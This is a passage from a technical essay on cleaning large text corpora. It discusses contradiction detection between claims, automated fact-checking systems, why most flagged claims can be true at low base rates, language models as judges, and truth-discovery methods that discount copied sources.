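A set of *N* claims contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so a billion claims contain about 5 × 10¹⁷. Li and colleagues paid $3.90 to have GPT-5.6 label 3,006 VAST examples, or about 0.13 cents each. At that price, comparing every pair among a billion claims would cost about $650 trillion. Jev, a specialised model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, roughly matched GPT-5.6 on the same examples for seven cents in total, but comparing all the pairs with Jev would still cost about $12 trillion.

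Builders therefore use similarity search to choose candidate pairs. An embedding model turns each claim into a vector, a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the claims are. An index then finds each claim's 20 or so nearest neighbours, and the classifier compares the claim only with those. For a billion claims, that leaves at most 20 billion pairs, which would cost about $500,000 to classify with Jev or $26 million with GPT-5.6. Similarity search takes less computation because each vector is computed only once, whereas a classifier has to process both claims of every pair together. Xu and colleagues found that processing pairs together was at least 200 times slower than comparing vectors.

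The claims most similar to a given claim are its paraphrases, which can crowd opposing claims out of the search results. Xu and colleagues searched a set of debate arguments for the counter-argument to each one, while adding more and more rewordings of the original argument. They scored the top ten results from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right answer was nearer the top. An embedding model trained in the usual way scored 0.471 with one version of the argument in the corpus and 0.228 with three. On the web, a popular claim may have thousands of versions, and all 20 of its nearest neighbours could agree with it. The claim would then look uncontested because opposing claims never reached the classifier. Merging paraphrases before the search helps if the merging is accurate.

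Fixed similarity cut-offs can hide conflicts too. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a clinical system that looks for contradictions only between claims whose cosine similarity is at least 0.5 and below 0.8. It treats pairs that score higher as duplicates and pairs that score lower as being about different topics. "Antibiotics cure ulcers" and "Antibiotics do not cure ulcers" share nearly all their words, so the system could easily treat them as duplicates. It would also miss the conflict between "Bacteria cannot live in the human stomach" and a biopsy report that mentions spiral organisms if their similarity fell below 0.5, as it might.

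SparseCL, the method Xu and colleagues propose, rests on the idea that a contradiction usually matches the original on most points and differs on a few. They trained an embedding model so that the vectors of two contradictory passages differ mainly in a few coordinates. If *x* is the difference between two vectors with *d* coordinates, SparseCL computes

(√*d* − ‖*x*‖₁/‖*x*‖₂) / (√*d* − 1),

where ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in *x* and ‖*x*‖₂ is its length. The result is 1 if the vectors differ in a single coordinate and 0 if they differ equally in all of them. SparseCL adds a multiple of this number to the cosine similarity and ranks passages by the total. In the debate test its score stayed at about 0.62 however many rewordings the corpus held.

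SparseCL raised the ranking score from about 0.6 to above 0.9 on two collections for which GPT-4 had written the paraphrases and contradictions. But GPT-4's contradictions were crude. One describes ice hockey as a game played on grass by kicking a leather ball. On the original debate arguments, which people wrote, the average gain was only about 4.5 points.

Another option is to skip the search and give a language model the whole corpus. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works as the corpus grows. They group tasks by the number of small comparisons each one needs. Finding one fact in 100 documents takes at most 100 checks, while finding every contradiction can take 4,950, one for each pair. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters separately on each of 22 tasks. As the input grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words),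 the average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on tasks whose work grows in proportion to the corpus, and from 0.851 to 0.511 on tasks whose work grows with the square of the corpus or at a similar rate.

The usual ways of reducing the compute needed for long inputs did worst on the second group. One, block-sparse attention, processes each document separately and lets only the question and answer draw on all of them. It scored almost as well as the ordinary model on fact-finding, but on the harder tasks it scored 27% lower at 2,000 tokens and 66% lower at 32,000. It saves compute by not comparing documents with one another, but a search for contradictions requires those comparisons. Larger models would do better, but 32,000 tokens is only the length of a short book, so candidate search looks unavoidable for a web corpus.

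### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for existing contradictions in English Wikipedia. Their system, CLAIRE, takes one claim and has a language model alternate between searching and judging for up to ten steps, so that each finding can guide the next search. The model can also request a note that distinguishes people with the same name or explains a technical term. It then scores the claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to conflict with something else in Wikipedia.

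Repeated searching can find conflicts that no pair of claims reveals. One article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. Another placed the sentence in the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dated the seal impression from that tomb to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. The second and third articles contradict the first only when taken together, and a graph whose edges each join two claims cannot record that conflict.

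To estimate how common contradictions are, the Stanford team ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen claims. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. Allowing for the margin of error, that rate implies between 38 million and 122 million such claims in the whole encyclopedia. The true number is probably higher, since CLAIRE misses some. More than half the cases in a larger confirmed collection involved numbers, and many of those were off by one. In a more serious case, a table listed 1492 as the year the title Duke of Châtellerault was created, but that was the year its first holder was born. He received the title in 1515.

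The team also built a benchmark of 955 claims that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. Using GPT-4o, CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the test half correctly, compared with 59% for always answering "consistent". It gave a randomly chosen inconsistent claim a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one 75.1% of the time. A simpler system with one search and one judgement reached 69.0% and 73.0% on these two measures, so CLAIRE's extra steps added little. A current model would probably beat GPT-4o here. Many false alarms came from the kinds of pairs described above, such as facts from different dates. Others came from rounding, translated names and different people with the same name.

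CLAIRE did better as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with a browser extension that highlighted possible contradictions found by CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew to contain several contradictions. Editors complained about slowness and false alarms, but they could dismiss the false alarms after reading the evidence.

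People could not review every flag for a whole corpus. The Stanford estimates imply that English Wikipedia alone contains about 2.4 billion claims. If CLAIRE flagged the same share as in the random sample, people would have about 150 million flags to review. The annotators of the test set spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each claim, so the review would take around 16 million hours. Most edges in a claim graph of the web would therefore have to go unreviewed, and nearly half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were wrong.

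### Which side is right?

A curator cannot tell from a contradiction edge which claim to keep, even if the edge is perfect. Xu and colleagues had to supply true passages when they cleaned their corrupted corpus because, as they write, "we do not know which element in a contradiction pair is correct". To corrupt the corpus, they had replaced selected passages in a question-answering collection with three paraphrases each, then added three contradictions of each, which lowered search accuracy from 0.676 to 0.567. They then used SparseCL to delete the three passages that seemed to contradict each true passage most, and accuracy rose to 0.652.

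If the researchers had supplied false versions, the same procedure would presumably have deleted the true paraphrases. For example, a curator in 1985 who supplied a textbook on stomach acid could have used the procedure to remove the three pages about bacteria.

Wikipedia editors settle such conflicts by going back to the original sources. An automated system needs a score for each claim, and some scoring methods depend on the graph's edges. ClaimTrust spreads trust in sources through the graph, and other methods choose a set of claims that do not contradict each other. With either approach, wrongly marking "cures ulcers" and "does not cure ulcers" as a contradiction could lower the score of a true claim.

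## Checking claims against evidence

To find out which side of a contradiction is false, a curator has to look for evidence beyond the two claims. Automated fact-checking does this in four steps: choose the claims worth checking, retrieve evidence, give a verdict and explain it.

FEVER, a dataset from 2018, made "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence" the standard verdicts. Its annotators wrote about 185,000 claims by rewording or altering sentences from Wikipedia. To earn full credit for a "supported" or "refuted" verdict, a system also had to find the right sentences as evidence. AVeriTeC, from 2023, is closer to real fact-checking. It uses 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers, who do not always agree, had investigated, and its evidence comes from the open web. It adds a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The dataset is meant to exclude evidence published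 after each claim.

### From claim to explanation

Checking every claim could be feasible. At the GPT-5.6 price in the previous section, one short verdict on each of a billion claims would cost about $1.3 million, although retrieving and reading evidence would multiply that. A curator who wants to be selective can start with claims that many pages repeat or that have a contradiction edge. But relying on contradiction edges can miss false claims that no source has disputed yet. Before Warren and Marshall published, for example, the claim that acid causes ulcers might have had no such edge and so gone unchecked.

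Retrieval is hard when a claim does not name the things it is about. Jeon and Lee (2025), in *GraphCheck*, give the example of a claim about a musician "who is part of Tall Birds" and plays percussion for a band formed in Issaquah, Washington. The claim names neither the musician, Davey Brozowski, nor the band, Modest Mouse, and a search for Tall Birds may return pages about birds. Their system breaks the claim into short statements with placeholders for the musician and the band. It fills in the placeholders one at a time, using each name it finds in the next search, and tries up to five orders. Starting with the band probably works better here, because Issaquah is the more distinctive search term.

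Jeon and Lee tested how much retrieval matters by giving a small language model the right Wikipedia articles in addition to what its own search had found. On claims that need two articles, the model's macro F1 rose from 70.7 to 89.0 on EX-FEVER, a harder dataset related to FEVER, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 on HOVER. The model was therefore often misjudging HOVER claims even when it had the evidence.

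The verdict step is much like the entailment classification in the previous section: the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The explanation should let a person check the verdict quickly. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained small models to return the relevant sentences from a document, the type of error, a justification and a correction. They made the training data by having a language model insert known errors into accurate claims. One type of error turns a forecast of growth into a report of growth, which is similar to the error an extractor makes when it drops "may" from a claim.

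On 519 test examples built in the same way, their best model averaged 92% accuracy across the error types, and GPT-5 averaged 49%. On FRANK, an older benchmark with simpler scoring, the two models scored almost the same, at 77.2% and 76.5%. Most of the gap on the first test therefore seems to come from the trained model's familiarity with that particular set of errors. Even so, GPT-5 recognised only 41% of the error-free claims, so a curator who deleted everything it flagged would have lost more than half of the accurate ones.

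### Supported by a document, or true?

Many checkers judge a claim only against a document that the user supplies. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as grounded in a document if a typical reader would agree that it is true according to that document. Every other claim is ungrounded, whether the document contradicts it or never mentions it. This definition suits the checker's purpose, which is to catch a chatbot adding things that are not in the text it is summarising.

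Defining a claim as grounded when a given document supports it is of little use to a curator who wants to know whether the claim is true. Against a stomach textbook from 1985, "Excess stomach acid causes peptic ulcers" is grounded and "A bacterium living in the stomach causes most peptic ulcers" is ungrounded, even though the second claim is the true one. A checker with a perfect benchmark score would give both verdicts, because both are correct under the definition. If the textbook is also in the corpus that the curator is checking, the verdict adds no information beyond a count of the pages that make the claim.

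A checker that treats missing evidence as refutation will flag true claims as false, even if it interprets all the evidence it retrieves correctly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false and retrieval finds the decisive evidence for 80% of claims, true or false. If the checker flags every claim without support, it will flag all 50 false claims but also the 190 true claims whose evidence it never found, so only 21% of the flagged claims will be false. With a separate label for missing evidence, the same checker would mark 40 claims as refuted, all of them false, and label the other 200 as missing evidence.

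The true claims it flags will tend to be new or obscure, because less has been written about them. In the ulcer corpus, deleting whatever the textbooks do not mention would remove all three pages about bacteria. The split would go from 12–3 to 12–0, and the probability of "stress or acid" that minimises the training loss would rise from 0.8 to 1.

Some checkers learn to give claims that a document doesn't address the same label as claims it contradicts. For example, to make an ungrounded training example, Lei and colleagues have GPT-4o remove from the document a fact that the claim depends on. Benchmark results can hide the problem when claims without enough evidence are left out. EX-FEVER includes such claims, but Jeon and Lee dropped them to match HOVER, which has only "supported" and "not supported" labels.

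Jeon and Lee observed the effect of incomplete evidence on their own system, which rejects a claim if any part of it lacks support. On HOVER claims that need four articles, the system scored 55.8, while the same small model scored 59.7 when it judged the whole claim at once. Running the whole-claim check first, and the full system only on claims that failed it, raised the score to 63.1. They suggest that the whole-claim check does better partly because the model fills gaps in the evidence from memory. This helps on a benchmark, but it means that a curator's "supported" label may rest on what the model absorbed in training, which is the kind of text the curator set out to check.

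Long documents cause errors in the other direction. Lei and colleagues' checker splits a document into passages of around 400 to 550 tokens, scores the claim against each, and keeps the highest score. If a debunking article states a falsehood in one passage and refutes it in the next, the checker could mark the falsehood as grounded.

### Checkers that use graphs

Several recent checkers use knowledge graphs, which differ from claim graphs. In a knowledge graph, the nodes are things, such as paracetamol and the liver, and the edges are relations, such as "can harm". A claim is therefore one or a few edges, and builders usually write each edge as a triple of subject, relation and object.

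*GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares only its name with Jeon and Lee's system, extracts triples from both the document and the claim. In the paper's example, the document describes paracetamol as safe in recommended doses, and the claim describes it as safe in any amount. A neural network turns each set of triples into a numerical summary, and a language model reads both summaries alongside the text. The graphs are meant to help the language model connect facts far apart in a long document, without a separate call for each part of the claim.

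Chen and colleagues tested this on seven datasets, four general and three medical. They report balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%. Adding the graphs raised Llama 3.3 70B from 65.3% to 71.1%. MiniCheck, a specialised checker without graphs, scored 68.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger general model, scored 73.6%. So in 2025 the graphs helped less than using a bigger model. The system was weaker on long claims, probably because the triples left out details. On ExpertQA, which tests long answers to specialists' questions, it scored only 60.3%, though every other model scored lower.

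Lei and colleagues use graphs only to produce training data. They connect facts in a document into chains and have GPT-4o write claims that a reader can verify only by following the whole chain. Of the artificial claims used to train MiniCheck, 71% depended on a single link, compared with 43% to 51% of the claims that language models made in three kinds of task. A checker with under a billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o on a benchmark of 11 datasets when the harder examples were added to its training data. This is useful for a curator with a billion claims to check, because a small checker takes less compute to run.

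All of these systems need somebody to supply the right document. FAITH, a system that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, instead checks claims against a fixed body of medical knowledge. It uses the Unified Medical Language System, which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies into a graph of 3.4 million concepts and 23 million relationships. The researchers did not want to rely on a language model as judge, partly because attackers can poison its training data.

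FAITH uses GPT-4o to extract triples from an answer, then matches each subject and object to a concept in the graph, so that "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" count as the same concept. It then finds the shortest path between the two concepts. If a single link joins them, the claim's score is *S* × *u*, where *S* is the cosine similarity between the link's label and the relation in the claim, and *u* measures how closely the graph associates those two relations. For a longer path, *S* is the average over the links, and FAITH divides it by a sum with one term per link. The last link contributes 1/*u*, and each earlier link contributes *e*^(100·*PR*)/*u*, where *PR* measures how central the concept at the end of that link is. Long paths and paths through very general concepts, such as "disease", therefore produce lower scores. An answer's score is the average over its claims.

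Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and FAITH's scores correlated at 0.70 with their ratings. That is good for an automatic method, although it is based on at most 48 answers. FAITH was less reliable at finding the claim clinicians considered most wrong in an answer, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. That claim was among the five lowest-scoring ones in 84% of cases, so FAITH could still reduce how much a human reviewer has to read.

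If FAITH cannot match a claim to the graph, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the average. This is much better than calling the claim false, but it means FAITH would score an article with nine textbook statements and one discovery only on the nine statements. A medical graph from 1985 probably had no entry for the newly found stomach bacterium. A simple triple also cannot express "most" or the share of patients who recovered. FAITH's results got worse when a fifth of the concepts were deleted or a fifth more relationships were added at random, so its verdicts depend heavily on who maintains the graph and how well.

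### Why most flagged claims can be true

A checker that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and that the checker is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims. It flags 45 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones. Only about 32% of the flagged claims are false, so a curator who deletes every flagged claim would remove more than twice as many true claims as false ones.

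In general, if a share *b* of claims is false, and the checker flags a share *h* of the false claims and a share *f* of the true ones, then the share of flagged claims that are false is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A 5% rate of false claims is realistic for some subjects. Among the astronomy documents that Mohri and colleagues found to support or refute an exam answer, about 6% refuted it. In Chen and colleagues' seven datasets, between 10% and 68% of the claims were unsupported. If half of all claims were false, 90% of the same checker's flags would be right. Benchmark scores can therefore make a checker look far more reliable than it would be on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues' system had a balanced accuracy of roughly 71%. If a checker were right that often on both true and false claims, and 5% of claims were false, nearly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

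Deletion lowers the false share in the example from 5% to 0.6%, leaving five false claims among 860. It also removes a tenth of the true claims. A curator with plenty of text might accept that loss if it were random, but it probably would not be, since checkers are least reliable on claims that few documents discuss, and those are the hardest to replace.

Choosing better which claims to check is an easier way to raise the share of correct flags than building a better checker. If contradiction edges and other signs produced a queue in which 30% of the claims were false, 79% of the 90% checker's flags would be right. For 90% of its flags to be right on unselected claims, the checker would have to flag no more than about 0.5% of true claims while still catching 90% of false ones. A curator can also raise the threshold for a flag, but more falsehoods will then get through. Lei and colleagues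 use labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset, so a curator who did the same would need a labelled sample with a realistic share of false claims.

Giving flagged claims a lower weight wastes less data than deleting them. A flagged claim in the example still has a 68% chance of being true, which might justify a lower weight but hardly justifies deletion.

### Language models as judges

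The simplest checker is a language model that reads a claim and answers "true" or "false" without looking anything up. It may answer "true" just because the claim is familiar.

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, found some evidence of this. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-v2 a set of 211 false claims about climate change and kept the ones that each model correctly called false. They then reworded each claim in six uncertain ways, for example with "may", as a question or as something people believe. About 25% of the verdicts changed from "false" to something else. With phrases such as "It is believed", about half did. Some of these changes are reasonable, as the researchers point out, because "Some people believe the earth is flat" is a true statement.

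Each model also estimated, from 1 to 100, how often people make statements of that type. The higher the estimate, the more likely the model was to stop calling the statement false. A ten-point increase was associated with about double the odds of this change for GPT-4o, 1.6 times the odds for DeepSeek-v2 and 1.3 times for Llama 3.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. The frequencies are the models' own estimates, not counts from a corpus, and they explained little of the variation in verdicts, especially for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-v2. Every statement came from a false claim about one subject, and van de Sande and colleagues call the study exploratory. Wording that makes a claim sound more reasonable might both raise the frequency estimate and soften the verdict, without either causing the other. If the bias is real and general, a claim graph with such a judge would count repetition twice,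 once in the number of pages and again in the verdict.

A judge can also guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted),

which is the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model gave a wrong one when it should have admitted that it did not know. In November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The results page for the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

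A model can know a lot and still guess often. On the same results page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has lower accuracy but the best net score, 54. A curator choosing a judge should probably prefer the model that guesses less, since a verdict of "not enough evidence" does less harm than a confident wrong one. But these rates are for open questions about facts, and a curator would need to measure how often each model guesses when giving verdicts.

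Developers can get models to guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly.

### Retrieval, abstention and extra judges

A curator can avoid relying on one model's memory by giving the judge retrieved evidence, letting it abstain, and asking several judges. Each method has some experimental support.

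Retrieval helps a great deal when it finds the right documents, as Jeon and Lee's results on EX-FEVER show, but a false document can override a model's correct answer. *MISBENCH*, a benchmark described in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025), includes questions that models can answer correctly without help. When given one piece of misinformation as evidence, the models often stopped giving the correct answers. They were better at telling truth from misinformation when given a correct text alongside a false one. This supports using claim graphs because a contradiction edge can supply the opposing text that an ordinary search might miss.

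Zhou and colleagues tested abstention on medical exam questions. They withheld between 5% and 50% of GPT-4o's answers, starting with the lowest FAITH scores, and accuracy on the rest rose more than when they withheld the answers GPT-4o was least certain about. Giving GPT-4o relevant facts from the medical graph for the low-scoring questions also improved accuracy. The explanations seemed to become more factual too, but that improvement is less convincing because the researchers used FAITH both to choose the questions and to grade the explanations.

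A chatbot that abstains can leave the question unanswered, but a curator still has to decide whether to keep the document. Deleting every document whose claims the judge could not verify would repeat the error of treating a lack of evidence as refutation. Keeping the document, perhaps with a tag, avoids this error but leaves any unverified falsehoods in the training data.

The value of extra checkers depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose a second checker, also right 90% of the time, examines each of the 140 flagged claims in the example. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, it will flag about 40 of the 45 false claims and only 9 or 10 of the 95 true ones, so about 81% of the claims that both checkers flag will be false. If it makes the same errors as the first checker, the figure stays at 32%.

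Running one model repeatedly is close to the second case. Van de Sande and colleagues asked each model for five verdicts on every statement and took the majority, and a quarter of the verdicts still changed with the wording. Models from different companies should differ more, but they were trained on much of the same web text. A curated knowledge graph makes other kinds of errors, such as missing concepts, so it may be a better check to pair with a language model than a second language model. But a graph and a model that draw on the same medical consensus will share its mistakes.

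## Scoring claims by how many sources repeat them

Counting sources is the easiest way to score a claim because the graph already records which sources make it. It requires no outside evidence, so it works even when a fact-checker finds no evidence about a claim. But it assumes that each source reached its answer independently, which is often false on the web.

### When the majority is right

The case for counting sources goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter picks the right one with the same probability *p*, and the voters' errors are independent. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the odd number of voters grows, with a probability that approaches 1. With *p* = 0.7, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and in a group of 15 it is right 95% of the time. With *p* = 0.3,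 the majority in a group of 15 is right only 5% of the time.

The ulcer corpus violates the independence condition because ten of its fifteen pages reprint two textbooks. It probably also violates the condition in a less obvious way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes may not be independent even when voters do not influence one another. People who have never met can share evidence, concepts and methods that push their votes in the same direction. For example, the two independently written pages that attribute ulcers to stress or acid may come from doctors who had both seen ulcers heal when patients took acid-reducing drugs.

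The theorem can still fail when voters share the same evidence, even though their remaining errors might then be independent. If the shared evidence is misleading, most voters will be wrong, and adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Asking doctors in 1985 what causes ulcers looks like such a case. A well-read doctor would probably have given the wrong answer, and polling a thousand such doctors would not have helped.

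Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much agreement is worth when voters share causes of error. Nine language models from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs from the entailment benchmark MNLI, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of two voters have an average correlation of φ, then *k* voters are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

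independent ones. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

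Some of these shared errors are probably on ambiguous pairs where the human majority's answer is debatable, so the real correlation may be lower. But the models did not see one another's answers, so a search for copying would have found nothing to discount.

### Weighting each vote

Truth discovery algorithms use the pattern of agreement among sources to estimate which claims are true and how accurate each source is. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) starts from a question with one true answer and *n* false ones. A source of accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A*. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the false answers, so it gives each with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*.

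Suppose the answer *v* is true. Each source that gave *v* was right, which had probability *A*. Each of the others gave a particular wrong answer, which had probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. If the sources are independent, the probability of the votes is the product of these terms.

Now divide that product by the product of (1 − *A*)/*n* over every source, which is the same number whichever answer is true. The terms for sources that disagreed with *v* cancel, and each source that gave *v* leaves a factor of

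*A* ÷ ((1 − *A*)/*n*) = *nA*/(1 − *A*).

If all the answers were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes each answer's probability proportional to the product of the factors for the sources that support it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each source adds log(*nA*/(1 − *A*)) to its answer's score. A source that is as accurate as guessing, with *A* = 1/(1 + *n*), adds nothing, and a less accurate source lowers the score.

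Suppose every page in the ulcer corpus has an accuracy of 0.7 and the only possible answers are "stress or acid" and "a bacterium", so that *n* = 1. Each vote multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Twelve votes against three leave a surplus of nine, and (7/3)⁹ is about 2,050. The formula therefore gives odds of about 2,050 to 1 for the wrong answer, whereas a plain count of 12 to 3 would at least show that the sources disagree.

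### Estimating claims and sources in turn

A curator rarely knows how accurate each source is, so truth-discovery algorithms estimate accuracy from the answers themselves. They start by assuming that every source is equally accurate and use the formula to compute the probability of each answer. They then set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers, recompute the probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. A source that often gives well-supported answers gains weight, which raises the scores of its other answers.

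Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with five sources that state where five database researchers work. Source 1 is right about all of them.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
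| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

With only the first three sources, a majority vote is right about everyone except Carey, for whom it is tied. The weighted score breaks the tie. With accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4 and five possible false answers, the three sources contribute factors of about 162, 7.5 and 3.3, which gives UC Irvine a probability of about 92%.

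The loop can overrule a majority, but only if something distinguishes the better sources. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two list Kenya for Barack Obama and only one lists Hawaii, but truth discovery correctly selects Hawaii.

An algorithm probably could not get that row from the table alone. Sources 2 and 3 agree about three politicians, and all three sources disagree about Gandhi. Source 1 agrees with source 2 about George Washington and with source 3 about Obama. The pattern of agreement is therefore symmetric between sources 2 and 3, so an algorithm that starts by trusting all sources equally has no basis for preferring either. If it favoured source 3, it would report just as confidently that Washington was born in Maryland and Obama in Kenya. Breaking the tie requires something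 from outside the table, such as trust that the curator fixes in advance.

### Detecting copies

Sources 4 and 5 in the table of researchers copied from source 3, and source 5 also introduced its own error. Counting these two sources makes the majority answer wrong for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. A simple measure of overlap would not reliably identify the copiers, because sources 1 and 2 also share three of their five answers without any copying.

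The useful clue is whether the shared answers are false. Accurate sources agree on the truth because there is only one truth to find, but there are many ways to be wrong, so two independent sources seldom make the same mistake. They give the same true answer with probability *A*₁*A*₂ and the same false one with probability (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)/*n*. If the second source copies each answer from the first with probability *c*, the chance of a shared false answer rises to

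(1 − *A*₁)*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)/*n*.

If both accuracies are 0.7, *c* is 0.8, and each question has 100 possible false answers, a shared false answer is about 267 times as likely when one source copies the other as when the two are independent. A shared true answer is only 1.3 times as likely, and a disagreement is one-fifth as likely. The algorithm multiplies these ratios over all the questions that both sources answer.

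For the table of researchers, suppose there are five false answers, *c* is still 0.8, and half of all pairs of sources are independent. Sources 1 and 2, which share three true answers and no false ones, are independent with probability of about 0.91. For sources 3 and 4, which share three false answers and each have an accuracy of 0.4, the probability is below 0.001.

The algorithm keeps part of a suspected copier's vote because a copier may check some answers or add its own. It counts the sources one at a time and multiplies each vote by the estimated probability that the source answered independently of those already counted. With *c* = 0.8, a source that is certain to be a copier of one earlier source keeps a fifth of its vote, and a second copier of the same text keeps a twenty-fifth.

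On the ulcer corpus, five reprints of a textbook would together count for about 1.25 votes. The total for stress or acid would drop from twelve votes to 4.5, and the odds in favor would fall from 2,050:1 to about 3.6:1. If each textbook gets exactly one vote, stress or acid leads by four votes to three, and the odds are 7:3 in its favor. If the curator removes all ten reprints and gives the textbooks no vote, the bacterium leads by three votes to two, and the odds are 7:3 in its favor.

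So the winner depends on whether the textbooks count as sources. They should be left out if they only summarised the two independent works, but the vote counts don't show whether they also drew on other evidence. Still, removing the copies changes the result from near certainty to a nearly even split, which describes what was known in 1985 much better.

Copies would be harder to detect from the answers alone here than in the researchers' table. With only one possible wrong answer (*n* = 1), everyone who is wrong agrees, so a shared false answer is only about 2.9 times as likely under copying as under independence. One shared error is therefore weak evidence of copying, but ten shared errors on other yes-or-no questions would multiply to a ratio in the tens of thousands.

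Popular misconceptions cause a related problem. The basic model assumes that errors spread evenly over the false answers, so two doctors who believe the same myths can look like copiers even if neither copied the other. Discounting their votes may still be sensible, since a shared misconception makes their answers dependent.

### The bookshop study

Dong and colleagues tested their method on 24,364 listings that 877 shops had posted on the marketplace AbeBooks.com for 1,263 computer science books. The shops gave an average of four different author lists per book, and as many as 23. For 100 randomly chosen books, the researchers took the correct list from the cover.

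Plain voting produced the right author list for 71 of the 100 books, a precision of .71. Estimating each shop's accuracy raised precision to .79, and detecting copies without estimating accuracy raised it to .83. Doing both raised it to .87, and also giving some credit to similar author lists raised it to .89, a further gain of two books. Stronger evidence comes from the whole collection, where plain voting disagreed with the method that used accuracy and copying on 143 books. Voting was right on 15 of them, the other method was right on 119, and both were wrong on nine.

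A curator who trusts only the most copied sources may get worse results. When the researchers took a vote among only the ten most copied shops, precision fell to .58. These were mostly big shops, listing 460 books on average, while a typical shop listed 28. Three of the larger ones had an estimated accuracy of only about 55%. Small shops seem to have copied from the shops with the most listings.

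The study is good evidence that detecting copies helps, but a claim graph is a less favourable setting. Author lists can go wrong in many ways, and the researchers set *n*, the number of possible errors, to 100. The 46 shops with enough listings to check had an average accuracy of .54. A vote from a shop with that accuracy multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by about 118. On a claim that is simply true or false, an equally accurate source multiplies them by less than 1.2. Bookshops' errors also tend to be slips, such as a missing author, whereas curators worry most about errors that many people believe.

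Other comparisons have been less favorable to truth discovery in general. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, ran 12 algorithms on artificial and real data and found that none was consistently the most precise, and that results varied with the dataset and parameter settings. In a small example with four sources and four researchers, an algorithm that accounts for copying between sources got three workplaces right, while TruthFinder got one. TruthFinder chose AT&T over Microsoft Research as Bernstein's workplace, with confidence scores of 0.50101 and 0.50100. Berti-Équille also worked on the bookshop study, so this criticism comes from within the field.

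### Copies that win the first round

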